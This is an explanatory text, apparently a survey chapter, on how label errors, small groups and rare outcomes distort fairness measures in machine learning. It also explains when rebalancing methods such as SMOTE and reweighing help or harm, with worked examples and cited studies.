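### Guessed and real exam results

Researchers can see how often recorded labels are wrong only when they also have a better label for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, built such a dataset from the Portuguese school records in Student Performance. They used each pupil's real pass or fail as the fair label and people's guesses of that result as the biased label.

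Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, describes the experiment in detail. Volunteers from social media and survey-exchange websites each read eight short profiles of pupils, with a first name and facts such as study time and alcohol consumption. They ranked the pupils and guessed each one's grade out of 20. Some first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. In an earlier trial, the researchers swapped the sex on some profiles, and for several of these profiles, people guessed a lower grade when the pupil was presented as a boy.

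The table shows the biased label that Lenders and Calders derived from the rankings.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 428 | 428 |
| Really passed | 84% | 81% |
| Passed according to the biased label | 76% | 58% |
| Real passes that the biased label counts as passes | 85% | 70% |
| Real fails that the biased label counts as passes | 25% | 9% |

The biased label widened the real gap between boys and girls from 3.5 points to about 18. Some of the increase came from the guessers' stereotypes about drinkers rather than their beliefs about boys as such. Among the 191 pupils with very high alcohol consumption, the biased label wrongly failed similar shares of girls (37%) and boys (34%), but 148 of these pupils were boys, so the stereotypes about drinkers harmed boys more.

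Lenders and Calders then trained models on the biased label with four bias-reduction methods and scored them on held-out pupils. Two of the methods aimed for equal pass rates: massaging, which changes the training labels of borderline pupils, and exponentiated gradient reduction, which repeatedly changes the weight of different errors during training. Both looked effective when scored on the biased label. On the real results, they narrowed the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than an uncorrected model. They passed more boys, but often the wrong ones. A third method, situation testing, which looks for pupils whose label differs from those of similar pupils in the other group, did well on the real results when combined with logistic regression.

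Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the same pupils in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of ten bias-reduction methods. They trained models on the biased label at several strengths of correction, then scored them on both that label and the real results. On the biased label, a smaller gap between groups came with lower accuracy, as is usual, but on the real results fairness and accuracy rose together. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased label did worse on the real results, so ranking them by the biased label would have favoured the wrong methods.

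The trade-off disappeared because a model scores higher against the biased label when it fails boys who had passed but were recorded as failing. Predicting a pass for those boys lowers measured accuracy but brings the predictions closer to the truth. This result depends on the real pass rates being nearly equal. Where real base rates differ widely, forcing equal selection rates would reduce real accuracy as well.

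The evidence from these tests is also narrower than it may appear from the number of papers, because they all use the same 856 pupils. The guessers were volunteers, not teachers. They knew eight facts about each pupil, and the researchers deliberately encouraged a stereotype in some of them. The real exam results may reflect unfairness, for example if some families could pay for private lessons. Lenders therefore advises against using the data to test whether a method makes up for unequal opportunities.

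### Expert and automated labels for the same images

Some medical images have both expert labels and cheaper automated ones, so researchers can study label errors that nobody introduced on purpose. *False Confidence* (2026) scored a model's outlines of the neck vertebrae in 76 images against both kinds of label. The overlap was about 0.89 with the expert outlines and about 0.97 with the automated ones, where 1 is perfect. The second score was higher because the model and the labelling software had learned partly from the same expert examples and made similar mistakes.

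The automated labels made the difference between age groups smaller, but also reduced random variation enough to make the difference statistically significant. Patients over 60 had the worst results on both sets of labels, probably because age-related changes make the spine harder to outline. The difference was at most 2.7 points, which *False Confidence* describes as clinically negligible.

Automated labels can also exaggerate a gap. *False Confidence* cites an earlier study in which the errors in the automated labels were independent of the model's. The ratio between the groups' scores fell from 0.871 on expert labels to 0.815 on automated ones. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that automated labels for breast MRI scans misstated how biased a model was against younger patients, and that models trained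 on such labels learned the bias and amplified it. Automated labels can therefore overstate or understate a gap, depending on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labels.

### Adding errors on purpose

Few datasets have two labels, so most researchers start with an ordinary dataset, change some of its labels and keep the original ones for testing. Ceccon and colleagues changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. The table shows the resulting gap in true positive rates on unchanged test labels. The last column gives the AUC of a second model that predicts a person's group from the other features.

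| Dataset and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed | How well features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Census employment task, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

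Wrong labels widened the gap between groups much more than removing the disadvantaged group from the training data did. The effect was strongest where the features reveal the group, because a model can then learn a stricter standard for that group alone. Where the features don't reveal the group, the model learns a stricter standard for everyone. On the census task, the gap stayed small because the true positive rate fell in both groups.

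A gap measured on labels with added errors can shrink while the real gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an example from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. When the researchers raised the level of label errors from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the real gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

### Group size and separability in mammograms

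Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested how the effect of wrong labels depends on the affected group's size and on whether a model can recognise the group. They used about 192,000 mammograms, which radiologists had sorted into four categories of breast density from A (lowest) to D (highest), and trained a model to separate C and D (dense) from A and B (not dense). In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in category C as not dense.

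The images were grouped by the maker of the X-ray machine, which a model could recognise perfectly. For comparison, the researchers also divided the images at random into three groups that no model could tell apart. They set the threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 10% on a validation set, which is data set aside for such choices. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels containing the same errors as the training data. All final scores in the table use correct labels.

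| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | TPR in that group, no wrong labels | TPR, correct validation labels | TPR, wrong validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When the wrong labels affected Hologic images, the harm came mainly from how the threshold was set. The model still gave most dense images high scores, but wrong validation labels caused many of them to be counted as false alarms. To keep false alarms at 10%, the researchers had to raise the threshold, and the model then missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images. Using correct validation labels almost completely prevented this.

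A few correctly labelled images did not help the two small groups much. The model had learned to give lower scores to dense images from Fujifilm or GE machines, while the Hologic images largely determined the threshold. A hospital with a few correctly labelled images could therefore fix the errors in a large group by resetting one threshold, but a small group that the model can recognise would need better training labels or its own threshold.

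With the random groups and wrong validation labels, the true positive rate fell to about 0.83 in all three thirds, including the two with correct labels, so comparing the groups would not reveal this loss.

Stanley and colleagues used machine makers as a convenient substitute for groups of people, and did not test whether the results hold for race or sex. They note that models can recognise self-reported race almost perfectly from chest X-rays, while sex is harder to recognise from eye images. They tested only one error rate in one direction, and assumed that the original density labels were correct.

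### Label errors compared with missing people

Wrong labels and missing people distort different measures. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, started with Student Performance, a Portuguese school dataset, and two courses from OULAD, the Open University data, because women and men in these records pass at similar rates. They treated the original records as fair and created biased versions. To bias the labels, they lowered one group's scores, added random noise and reapplied the usual pass mark. In Student Performance, a bias level of 0.2 lowers each boy's score by about 2 marks out of 20. To create selection bias, they removed students, sometimes at random and sometimes mainly the weaker students of one group.

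Label errors distorted accuracy and equalized odds but left statistical parity unchanged. Selection bias distorted all the measures, statistical parity most. For example, if weaker men never enter the dataset, a model may seem to pass men and women at equal rates even though it would pass men at a lower rate than women in the whole population.

The choice of fairness method depends on the type of error in the data. On one OULAD course with biased labels, reject option classification, which changes borderline decisions, was among the best methods when scored on the fair labels but scored poorly on the biased ones. Massaging, which changes labels, scored well on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair ones. Where the labels were correct but students were missing, massaging did more harm because it changed correct labels. Several other methods improved both fairness and accuracy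 on the fair labels.

These results depend on the assumption that the groups would have equal pass rates in a fair world. That assumption favours methods that enforce equal rates and methods that drop the protected attribute, so neither result would necessarily hold where the groups really differ.

### Why added errors are simpler than real ones

Some researchers generate the whole dataset so that they know every cause of the bias. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) used the BiasOnDemand program to create 30,000 records with two features and known amounts of group imbalance and label bias. They adjusted the settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias. Data like these can show whether a method corrects a particular kind of error, but not how common or severe that error is in real bank or hospital records.

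Adding errors to real records keeps the features realistic. It is also the best design for establishing cause, because a researcher can change the error rate and leave everything else the same. But the added errors are usually much simpler than real ones. Ceccon and colleagues changed labels at random in one group and one direction. In the experiment by Lenders and Calders, the errors depended on pupils' habits as well as their sex, and a quarter of the girls who had failed received a pass. A method that does well against random changes may miss errors like these.

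Researchers can also add exactly the type of error their method assumes, which makes the method look better than it is. The labels they treat as correct may already be wrong. The chest X-ray labels in the test by Ceccon and colleagues came from software that read radiologists' reports, so "unbiased" there means only that the researchers added no further errors.

### Checking a dataset that has only one label

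The most useful step is to look for a second label. Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible target labels before choosing one. A health survey that counts visits may also include questions about people's health, and a school file may contain both marks and final results. If a model's gap between groups differs greatly between the two labels, at least one is a poor measure of the outcome.

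If a dataset has no second label, experts can recheck a random sample of records. The sample has to include people with a negative label, since some of them may be cases that the records missed. In the example of groups A and B, rechecking 200 people recorded as healthy in each group would find about 8 ill people in group A and 29 in group B, enough to show that a healthy label is wrong more often in group B.

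Such a sample can also help to correct a model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) built the probability of a wrong label into training, with a separate probability for each group and each direction of error. On the pupils' data, the method predicted real results better than the usual corrections did. In simulated data with a 30% error rate, it worked best when given the correct rate, but small mistakes in the rate did little harm. The rate has to come from outside knowledge or a rechecked sample, because when a model estimates the error rate and the outcome together, several different answers can fit the records equally well.

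Some warning signs can be calculated from the dataset itself. Ceccon and colleagues propose the separation difference, which tests whether a model ranks the positive cases of one group less clearly above the negative cases. With A as the advantaged group, it is

½ × [(AUC in A − AUC in B) + (P(A⁺ > B⁻) − P(B⁺ > A⁻))],

where P(A⁺ > B⁻) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive person from A scores higher than a randomly chosen negative person from B. A high value suggests that the labels in group B are less reliable. When the researchers added label errors, the value rose clearly on nearly every dataset, though hardly at all on COMPAS.

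The measure can still miss serious errors. Suppose a model gives ill people a score equal to their chance of being recorded as ill, 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and gives healthy people 0. The separation difference is only about 0.05. It is exactly zero for both the perfect model and the copying model. Ceccon and colleagues set no threshold for a worrying value, and they warn that real differences between groups can look the same as label bias. They also suggest checking how well the features reveal the protected attribute, because label errors do more damage to one group when the features reveal it.

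Other checks look for individual records whose labels may be wrong. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training record contributed to a model's mistakes on test records, and marks the most influential ones as possible errors. The method found deliberately changed labels in CheXpert and in a set of handwritten digits. On real data, however, test labels may also be wrong, so an apparent mistake may be a correct prediction. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) tests whether the prediction for one person would change if up to a chosen number of training labels were wrong. This can show an applicant how sensitive a refusal is to label errors, but not whether the training labels are actually wrong.

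When software generates the labels, *False Confidence* recommends checking how closely the model's predictions match them. If the predictions match these labels far more closely than they match experts' labels, that suggests the software and the model share mistakes.

If no records can be rechecked, a researcher can still calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the recorded base rates are 27% and 18%. If doctors recorded 90% of ill people in group A and 60% in group B, both true base rates are 30%. If they recorded 90% in both groups, the true rates are 30% and 20%, so the groups do differ. The records are compatible with both cases, so a paper that reports the gap should say which recording rates it assumes and why they are plausible.

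## How small groups and rare outcomes distort fairness measures

Even when every label is correct, a measured gap between two groups can come from chance, because another test sample from the same population would give somewhat different rates. Rates vary more between samples when they are calculated from fewer people. A group's true positive rate uses only the positives in that group, so the estimate can be very imprecise even when the dataset has thousands of records.

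### Eleven positives in 10,000 records

Suppose a bank tests a fraud model on 10,000 applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, which is close to the rate in the Bank Account Fraud suite. If 10% of the applications come from a minority group with the same fraud rate as the majority, the test set holds 11 frauds from the minority and 99 from the majority. Suppose the model finds half of the frauds in each group in the long run, so the true equal opportunity difference is zero.

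The model will find 5 or 6 of the 11 minority frauds in about 45% of such test sets. In the other 55% it will find at most 4 or at least 7, and the measured rate will be 0.36 or lower, or 0.64 or higher. The usual formula for the standard error of the difference, where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of positives in the two groups, is

SE = √[TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁) / P₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂) / P₂].

The standard error here is √(0.25/11 + 0.25/99) = 0.159. The 95% confidence interval, a range that includes the true difference in about 95 of 100 test sets, is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or ±0.31. When the true difference is zero, the average size of the measured gap is about 0.8 standard errors, so tests of this perfectly fair model will show an average gap of 0.13.

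Nine tenths of the variance comes from the 11 minority frauds. Adding 81,000 majority applications would shrink the interval only from ±0.31 to ±0.30, while adding 9,000 minority applications would shrink it to ±0.14. To reach ±0.05 with the same mix of applications, the bank would need about 390,000 applications, including roughly 430 minority frauds.

The same test set measures other gaps quite precisely. The table assumes that the model wrongly flags 5% of honest applications in both groups.

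| Measure | Minority records it uses | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 11 frauds | ±0.31 |
| Precision | About 55 flagged applications | ±0.08 |
| Selection rate | 1,000 applications | ±0.015 |
| False positive rate | 989 honest applications | ±0.014 |

The bank can therefore check whether it rejects honest minority customers too often, but not whether it misses more fraud committed in their names. In Law School, about nine in ten students pass the bar exam, so the false positive rate, which is calculated from the students who fail, is less certain than the false negative rate. A small dataset can also give a more precise estimate than a large one. With 1,000 records, two equal groups and 30% positives, each group has 150 positives, and the interval for the true positive rate gap is ±0.11, about a third as wide as with the bank's 10,000 records.

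The standard error also determines the smallest gap that a test set can reliably detect. Researchers usually aim for a power of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. That requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.45 for the bank. If the model found 50% of majority frauds and 30% of minority frauds, the bank's test would probably miss this gap of 0.20.

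Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, applied this idea to artificial records of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, comparing groups on 15 attributes. They defined the gap between groups as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, and calculated the detectable gap from the number of positives in the smallest group.

| Attribute | Average gap | Positives in the smallest group | Detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
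|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but the evidence for it was weaker because one racial group had only nine positives. None of the 16 diseases had a significant gap by age, but the test could reliably find only gaps of 0.33 or more, so the age groups may well have received different treatment. The detectable gap is a rough guide because its formula assumes both groups are the size of the smallest one, and some attributes reached significance with gaps below it. The data are artificial, so the gaps are not evidence about real patients.

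### Every possible result for 56 records

Brzezinski and colleagues studied six fairness measures without using any dataset or model. The results of testing a model on two groups can be summarized in eight counts, with four confusion matrix cells for each group. For 56 records, there are 553,270,671 possible sets of counts. The researchers generated all of them, calculated the measures for each, and examined how the values changed as the share of positives (IR) and the share of the protected group (GR) varied from 1/28 to 27/28.

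| Measure | Effect of a scarce outcome | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference, accuracy difference | Mild; many values remain possible | A group has no records |
| Equal opportunity difference | Few possible values and many exact zeros when positives are rare | A group has no positives |
| Predictive equality difference | Few possible values and many exact zeros when negatives are rare | A group has no negatives |
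| Predictive parity difference | Few possible values and many exact zeros; also lopsided when group sizes differ | The model flags nobody in a group |

The extreme case of only 2 positives among the 56 records shows why zeros become common. These positives can be divided in ten ways by group and by whether the model finds them. In six of the ten, both positives belong to the same group, so the equal opportunity difference is undefined. In the other four, each group has one positive. The difference is zero if the model finds both or neither, and 1 or −1 if it finds only one. So half of the defined results count as perfectly fair, including the one in which the model misses both positives.

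Brzezinski and colleagues treat every confusion matrix as equally likely, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Most of the matrices belong to models that nobody would use, since models that are wrong more often than right count as much as good ones. The assumption also makes the two groups' true positive rates independent, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two such rates differ by about a third on average, far more than one would expect from one model applied to two groups. Readers therefore can't use the study's frequencies to judge whether a real gap is large.

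The same assumption explains why one finding seems to contradict the bank example: changing the group ratio hardly affects the equal opportunity difference, except that it is undefined more often. If every value of a rate is equally likely, a rate calculated from 3 positives varies about as much as one calculated from 300, whereas in real sampling the rate from 300 positives is much steadier. The study therefore does not show that fairness measures are reliable for small groups. Its most useful results are those on undefined values and on the number of possible values, which do not depend on how likely each matrix is, though using 56 records exaggerates how often undefined values and exact zeros occur.

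The researchers also trained six types of model on samples of 1,100 people from Adult, with women as the protected group. They varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99% while keeping the sexes balanced, and repeated each test on 50 random splits. Differences in statistical parity and accuracy were the most stable. Differences in equal opportunity became erratic when high earners were rare, and the two measures that rely on predicted positives or negatives were even less stable. With 1% high earners, a test set of about 360 people contains three or four of them, or about two per sex, so each sex's true positive rate can take few values other than 0, 0.5 and 1.

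### ABROCA and the area that chance creates

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. If ROC_b(t) is the true positive rate of the baseline group, usually the majority, at the threshold where its false positive rate is t, and ROC_c(t) is the same for the comparison group, then

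ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_b(t) − ROC_c(t)| dt.

The absolute value matters when the curves cross. Suppose the baseline group's curve is 0.05 higher for false positive rates below one half and 0.05 lower above it. The two groups then have the same area under the curve (AUC), but ABROCA is 0.05. Gardner and colleagues argue that ABROCA suits education, where a school may use the same predictions to offer several kinds of help, each with a different threshold.

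But the absolute value also turns random differences into apparent bias. Two ROC curves drawn from limited data almost never match exactly, and every mismatch adds to the area, whichever group it favours. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this effect by simulation. They drew scores for two equally large groups from the same pair of normal distributions, so both groups had a true AUC of 0.8. They then trained a simple model on 80% of the records and calculated ABROCA on the rest, repeating the process 1,000 times for each sample size.

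| Test records | Median ABROCA when the true value is zero |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test records, 97.5% of the simulated ABROCA values were above about 0.03. The mathematics file of Student Performance has 395 pupils, so a 20% test set has 79. On a test set of that size, a fair model with an AUC of 0.8 would typically get an ABROCA above 0.08.

Imbalance made the problem worse. When 90% of the records came from one group, or 90% had the same outcome, the ABROCA values that arose by chance were higher and more spread out, and they were highest when both conditions held. The cause is again the small number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. A balanced test set of 1,000 records has 250 people in each combination, but with both imbalances the smallest has 10. For bell-shaped scores and a true AUC of 0.8, the gap in AUC expected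 by chance between the groups is then roughly 0.06, compared with 0.02 in the balanced case, and ABROCA cannot be smaller than the gap in AUC.

Gardner and colleagues applied ABROCA to five models that predicted dropout from 44 online courses with over four million learners, and found that ABROCA was associated with a course's gender imbalance. Part of this association can arise by chance, because imbalance raises ABROCA even for a fair model, although the effect should be small in courses of this size. In a single university course with 200 students, chance could account for the whole result.

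No standard statistical distribution fits ABROCA well, so an ordinary test such as a t-test is unsuitable. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes a randomization test instead:

1. Calculate ABROCA on the test set with the real group labels.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the test records at random, leaving each record's score and outcome in place.
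3. Calculate ABROCA again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, which gives the values that chance produces when group membership is unrelated to anything else.
5. Take the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one. This is the p-value, and a value under 0.05 counts as significant by convention.

Shuffling all the group labels at once distorts the test when base rates differ. Suppose a minority of 100 students includes 5 dropouts and a majority of 900 includes 180. After shuffling, the minority group has about 18 dropouts on average, so its ROC curve is steadier than the real one. The shuffled ABROCA values are therefore too low, and the test detects bias too easily. Roy and colleagues avoid this by shuffling labels only among people with the same outcome, which keeps each group's number of positives fixed.

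A bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the test records, is a poor substitute for a significance test. ABROCA is never negative, so its interval can exclude zero even when there is no bias. In the knowledge-tracing audit by Dang and colleagues, one ABROCA value of 0.004 had an interval of 0.005 to 0.016 but a p-value of 0.87.

The randomization test limits false positives but often fails to detect real bias. Borchers simulated its power with test sets of 100 to 2,000 records. With 1,000 records in two equal groups, power reached 0.8 only when the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, power stayed well below 0.8 even with 2,000 records. When 90% of the records came from one group or had the same outcome, power was low even with 2,000 records and a difference of 0.1. Test sets in education research rarely exceed 2,000 students, so many studies that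 found no bias were too small to detect moderate bias reliably. Low power may also explain why studies of similar models disagree.

These simulations are simpler than real student data because they use a single feature, bell-shaped scores and no missing values. Borchers also doesn't say how large an ABROCA must be to matter in practice. With data from a very large platform, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to affect any student.

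### Combinations of protected attributes

A model can treat women and men equally, and Black and White people equally, but still treat Black women worse than everyone else. Checking for this means splitting the data into more groups. In the Adult dataset, five racial categories, four age bands and two sexes give 40 combinations, many of which contain very few people.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest group in which a test could detect unequal treatment. If a model gives negative predictions to 90% of all people, a group needs at least 35 members to count as significantly disadvantaged, even if all of them get negative predictions. The chance of 35 negatives in a row at that rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the cut-off for one side of a two-sided 5% test. If half of all predictions are negative, a group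 of 10 is enough, but at least 9 of the 10 predictions must be negative.

The same reasoning applies to the true positive rate, except that the sample size is the number of positives in the group, not the number of people. In the bank example, the model misses half of all frauds, and it would have to miss at least 10 of the 11 minority frauds for the difference to be statistically significant.

Ferrara and colleagues use a standard interval, like the one in the bank example, if the subgroup and everyone else each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions. Otherwise they first assume that all rates are equally plausible, update that assumption with the observed counts, draw many possible rates from the result and take the middle 95% of the gaps between the two groups' rates. On 20 random splits of Adult and COMPAS, they compared this approach with a common rule that flags any gap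 in selection rates above 0.1. For one small group in COMPAS, the rule flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while the intervals led to the same conclusion every time. For one large group in Adult, the rule missed a gap that was small but statistically significant.

Another approach, proposed by Kearns and colleagues and described by Grazioso and colleagues, is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population. This stops tiny groups from dominating the result, but it can hide serious harm to them. A gap of 0.30 in a group that makes up 1% of the population becomes 0.003, while a gap of 0.03 in a group that makes up 20% becomes 0.006. Ferrara and colleagues found that no cut-off on these weighted gaps separated the significant cases from the others.

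Many papers report only the largest gap between any two groups, which tends to grow with the number of groups even if the model treats them all alike. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows by proof and simulation that several such summary measures are too high on average. The table gives the expected largest gap in true positive rates when every group has 11 positives and an underlying rate of 0.5, using the usual normal approximation.

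| Number of groups | Expected largest gap when no gap exists |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 |

A paper that compares ten combinations of sex and race instead of two sexes will usually report a larger gap, regardless of how the model behaves. Developers who try to remove that gap may give up accuracy to correct random noise.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A gap of 0.20 with an interval of 0.04 to 0.36 counts as 0.04, while the same gap with an interval of −0.05 to 0.45 counts as zero because the interval includes zero. Averaging these adjusted gaps across groups gives a more stable result than averaging the raw gaps. But very small groups almost always score zero, so a developer could improve the result by testing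 on fewer people, and the score is informative only when reported with the number of people in each group.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 40 groups receive equal treatment and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about two will appear to be treated unequally. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00125. A randomization test then needs about 800 shuffles to produce a p-value that low, since the smallest possible with 200 is about 0.005. The stricter threshold also makes real disparities harder to detect in each group, so it is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on where harm is most likely, than to test them all.

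A deeper disagreement is about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. A test that presumes equal treatment gives the model the benefit of the doubt, especially when groups are small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats this as both a moral and a statistical problem. It proposes testing whether a model works well enough for each group, instead of whether it works equally well for all groups. For example, a rule could require evidence that a fraud model finds at least 40% of the frauds in every group. With 11 minority frauds, the model would have to find at least 8 for the lower end of the 95% interval for its detection rate to exceed 40%. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it will often reject good models when groups are small, and someone still has to justify the 40% threshold.

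### What to report

A fairness result should be reported with the number of people in each combination of group and outcome, an uncertainty interval for each gap, and an estimate of the smallest gap the test could have detected. The table gives these for one possible result in the bank example, where the model finds 5 of the 11 frauds in the minority group and 50 of the 99 in the majority group.

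| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Frauds | 11 | 99 |
| Frauds found | 5 | 50 |
| True positive rate (95% interval) | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.41 to 0.60) |
| Equal opportunity difference (95% interval) | −0.05 (−0.31 to 0.23) | |
| Gap detectable with a power of 0.8 | About 0.45 | |

Without the last two rows, a reader would see a 5-point gap and probably conclude that the model is nearly fair. The interval shows that the model may find a much smaller share of frauds in the minority group than in the majority group, or a much larger one.

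The choice of interval matters when counts are small. If the model found all 11 frauds in the minority group, the simple formula would give that group's rate a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly. The table uses Newcombe's method, which calculates an interval for each group's rate and then combines them. For 11 out of 11, the group's interval runs from 0.74 to 1. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) recommends intervals instead of p-values, because readers tend to take a non-significant p-value as proof of fairness. It uses both Newcombe's method and bootstrapping, and suggests bootstrapping where larger groups are unavailable. Bootstrapping is risky for very small counts, though, because if all 11 frauds were found, every resample will also show all 11 found.

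An interval also covers only some of the uncertainty. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early-warning systems for students, has 42 students of unknown gender in its test set. After one bias correction, the group's true positive rate was 0.667, consistent with finding 12 of 18 positive cases, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.88. The audit calculated its intervals without retraining the correction methods, so they leave out the variation from training on different data.

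Choi and colleagues also advise reporting at least two fairness measures. In the bank example, the same test would look precise in a paper that reported only the false positive rate gap and very imprecise in one that reported only the true positive rate gap.

When a group is too small to give a useful interval, researchers can merge it with another group, collect more data or report that the question remains open. Merging can hide the difference they are looking for, as when studies of the Law School dataset combine Black and Asian American students. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions, but differences between institutions can then look like differences between groups, as they did in the hospital data. Choi and colleagues warn that collecting more records from a small minority also reduces its members' privacy and can expose them to more surveillance.

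## When rebalancing the data helps and when it does harm

When a group or an outcome is scarce and nobody can collect more records, researchers often rebalance the training data by dropping some records, repeating others, generating artificial ones or giving some more weight. None of these methods adds new people. In the hospital example, a rebalanced dataset still contains only 20 returning patients from group 2, but each has more influence on the model.

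### Balancing outcomes, groups or cells

Researchers can balance the two outcomes, the two groups, or the cells (each combination of group and outcome). The table shows the results for the hospital's 1,000 patients.

| Training data | Group 1: returned / did not | Group 2: returned / did not | Share who returned, group 1 / group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 / 640 | 20 / 180 | 20% / 10% |
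| Outcomes balanced by dropping records | 160 / 140 | 20 / 40 | 53% / 33% |
| Groups balanced by repeating group 2 | 160 / 640 | 80 / 720 | 20% / 10% |
| Cells balanced by dropping records | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 50% / 50% |

Balancing the outcomes raises the share of returning patients in both groups but leaves group 2 with the lower share. Balancing the groups makes the rare outcome slightly rarer, because group 2 has a lower share of returning patients and now makes up half of the data. Balancing the cells removes any link between group and outcome, but here it discards 92% of the records.

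### Dropping, repeating and inventing records

Random undersampling drops records from the larger class or group, and random oversampling repeats records from the smaller one. To bring every cell in the hospital data up to 640 records, a researcher would have to include 32 copies of each of the 20 returning patients in group 2. The model may then learn quirks of those 20 people.

The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), which Chawla and colleagues published in 2002, creates new records instead. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, set out how it works:

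1. Take a record x from the rare class.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours within that class.
3. Pick one of the five at random.
4. Place a new record at a random point on the line between the two, so that new record = x + λ × (neighbour − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

If a patient has had two earlier admissions and a blood sugar of 9.0, and the neighbour has had five admissions and a blood sugar of 10.0, then λ = 0.4 gives a new patient with a blood sugar of 9.4 and an impossible 3.2 admissions. Researchers can round such values or use SMOTE-NC, a version for data that mix numbers and categories. *Fairness Theatre*, the audit of early-warning systems for students, used SMOTE-NC because its records include categories such as programme type and citizenship status.

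Fairness variants of oversampling choose which artificial records to create by protected attribute as well as by outcome, so that they add records to the smallest combinations of the two. Claims for new variants need some caution, because Intharah and colleagues examined 69 studies that proposed a method for imbalanced data, and 68 reported that their own method was the best overall.

SMOTE also creates a privacy risk, because every artificial record lies on a line between two real records. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack by Ganev and colleagues that separated the real records from the artificial ones in a SMOTE-augmented dataset without error. The people exposed belong to the rare class, which in health and finance is often patients with the disease or borrowers who defaulted.

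### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps every record and changes how much each one counts in training. The method comes from work by Kamiran and Calders, who, as Brzezinski and colleagues describe it, wanted to remove bias from a dataset with the smallest possible changes to its proportions. Each record gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of records the cell would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the cell's actual share. In the hospital data, 80% of patients belong to group 1 and 18% of all patients returned.

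| Cell | Calculation | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, returned | 0.8 × 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.9 | 144 |
| Group 1, did not return | 0.8 × 0.82 / 0.64 | 1.025 | 656 |
| Group 2, returned | 0.2 × 0.18 / 0.02 | 1.8 | 36 |
| Group 2, did not return | 0.2 × 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.91 | 164 |

After weighting, the share of returning patients is 18% in each group, and the group sizes and the overall share are unchanged. Reweighing therefore removes the difference in base rates but does not reduce class imbalance or group imbalance.

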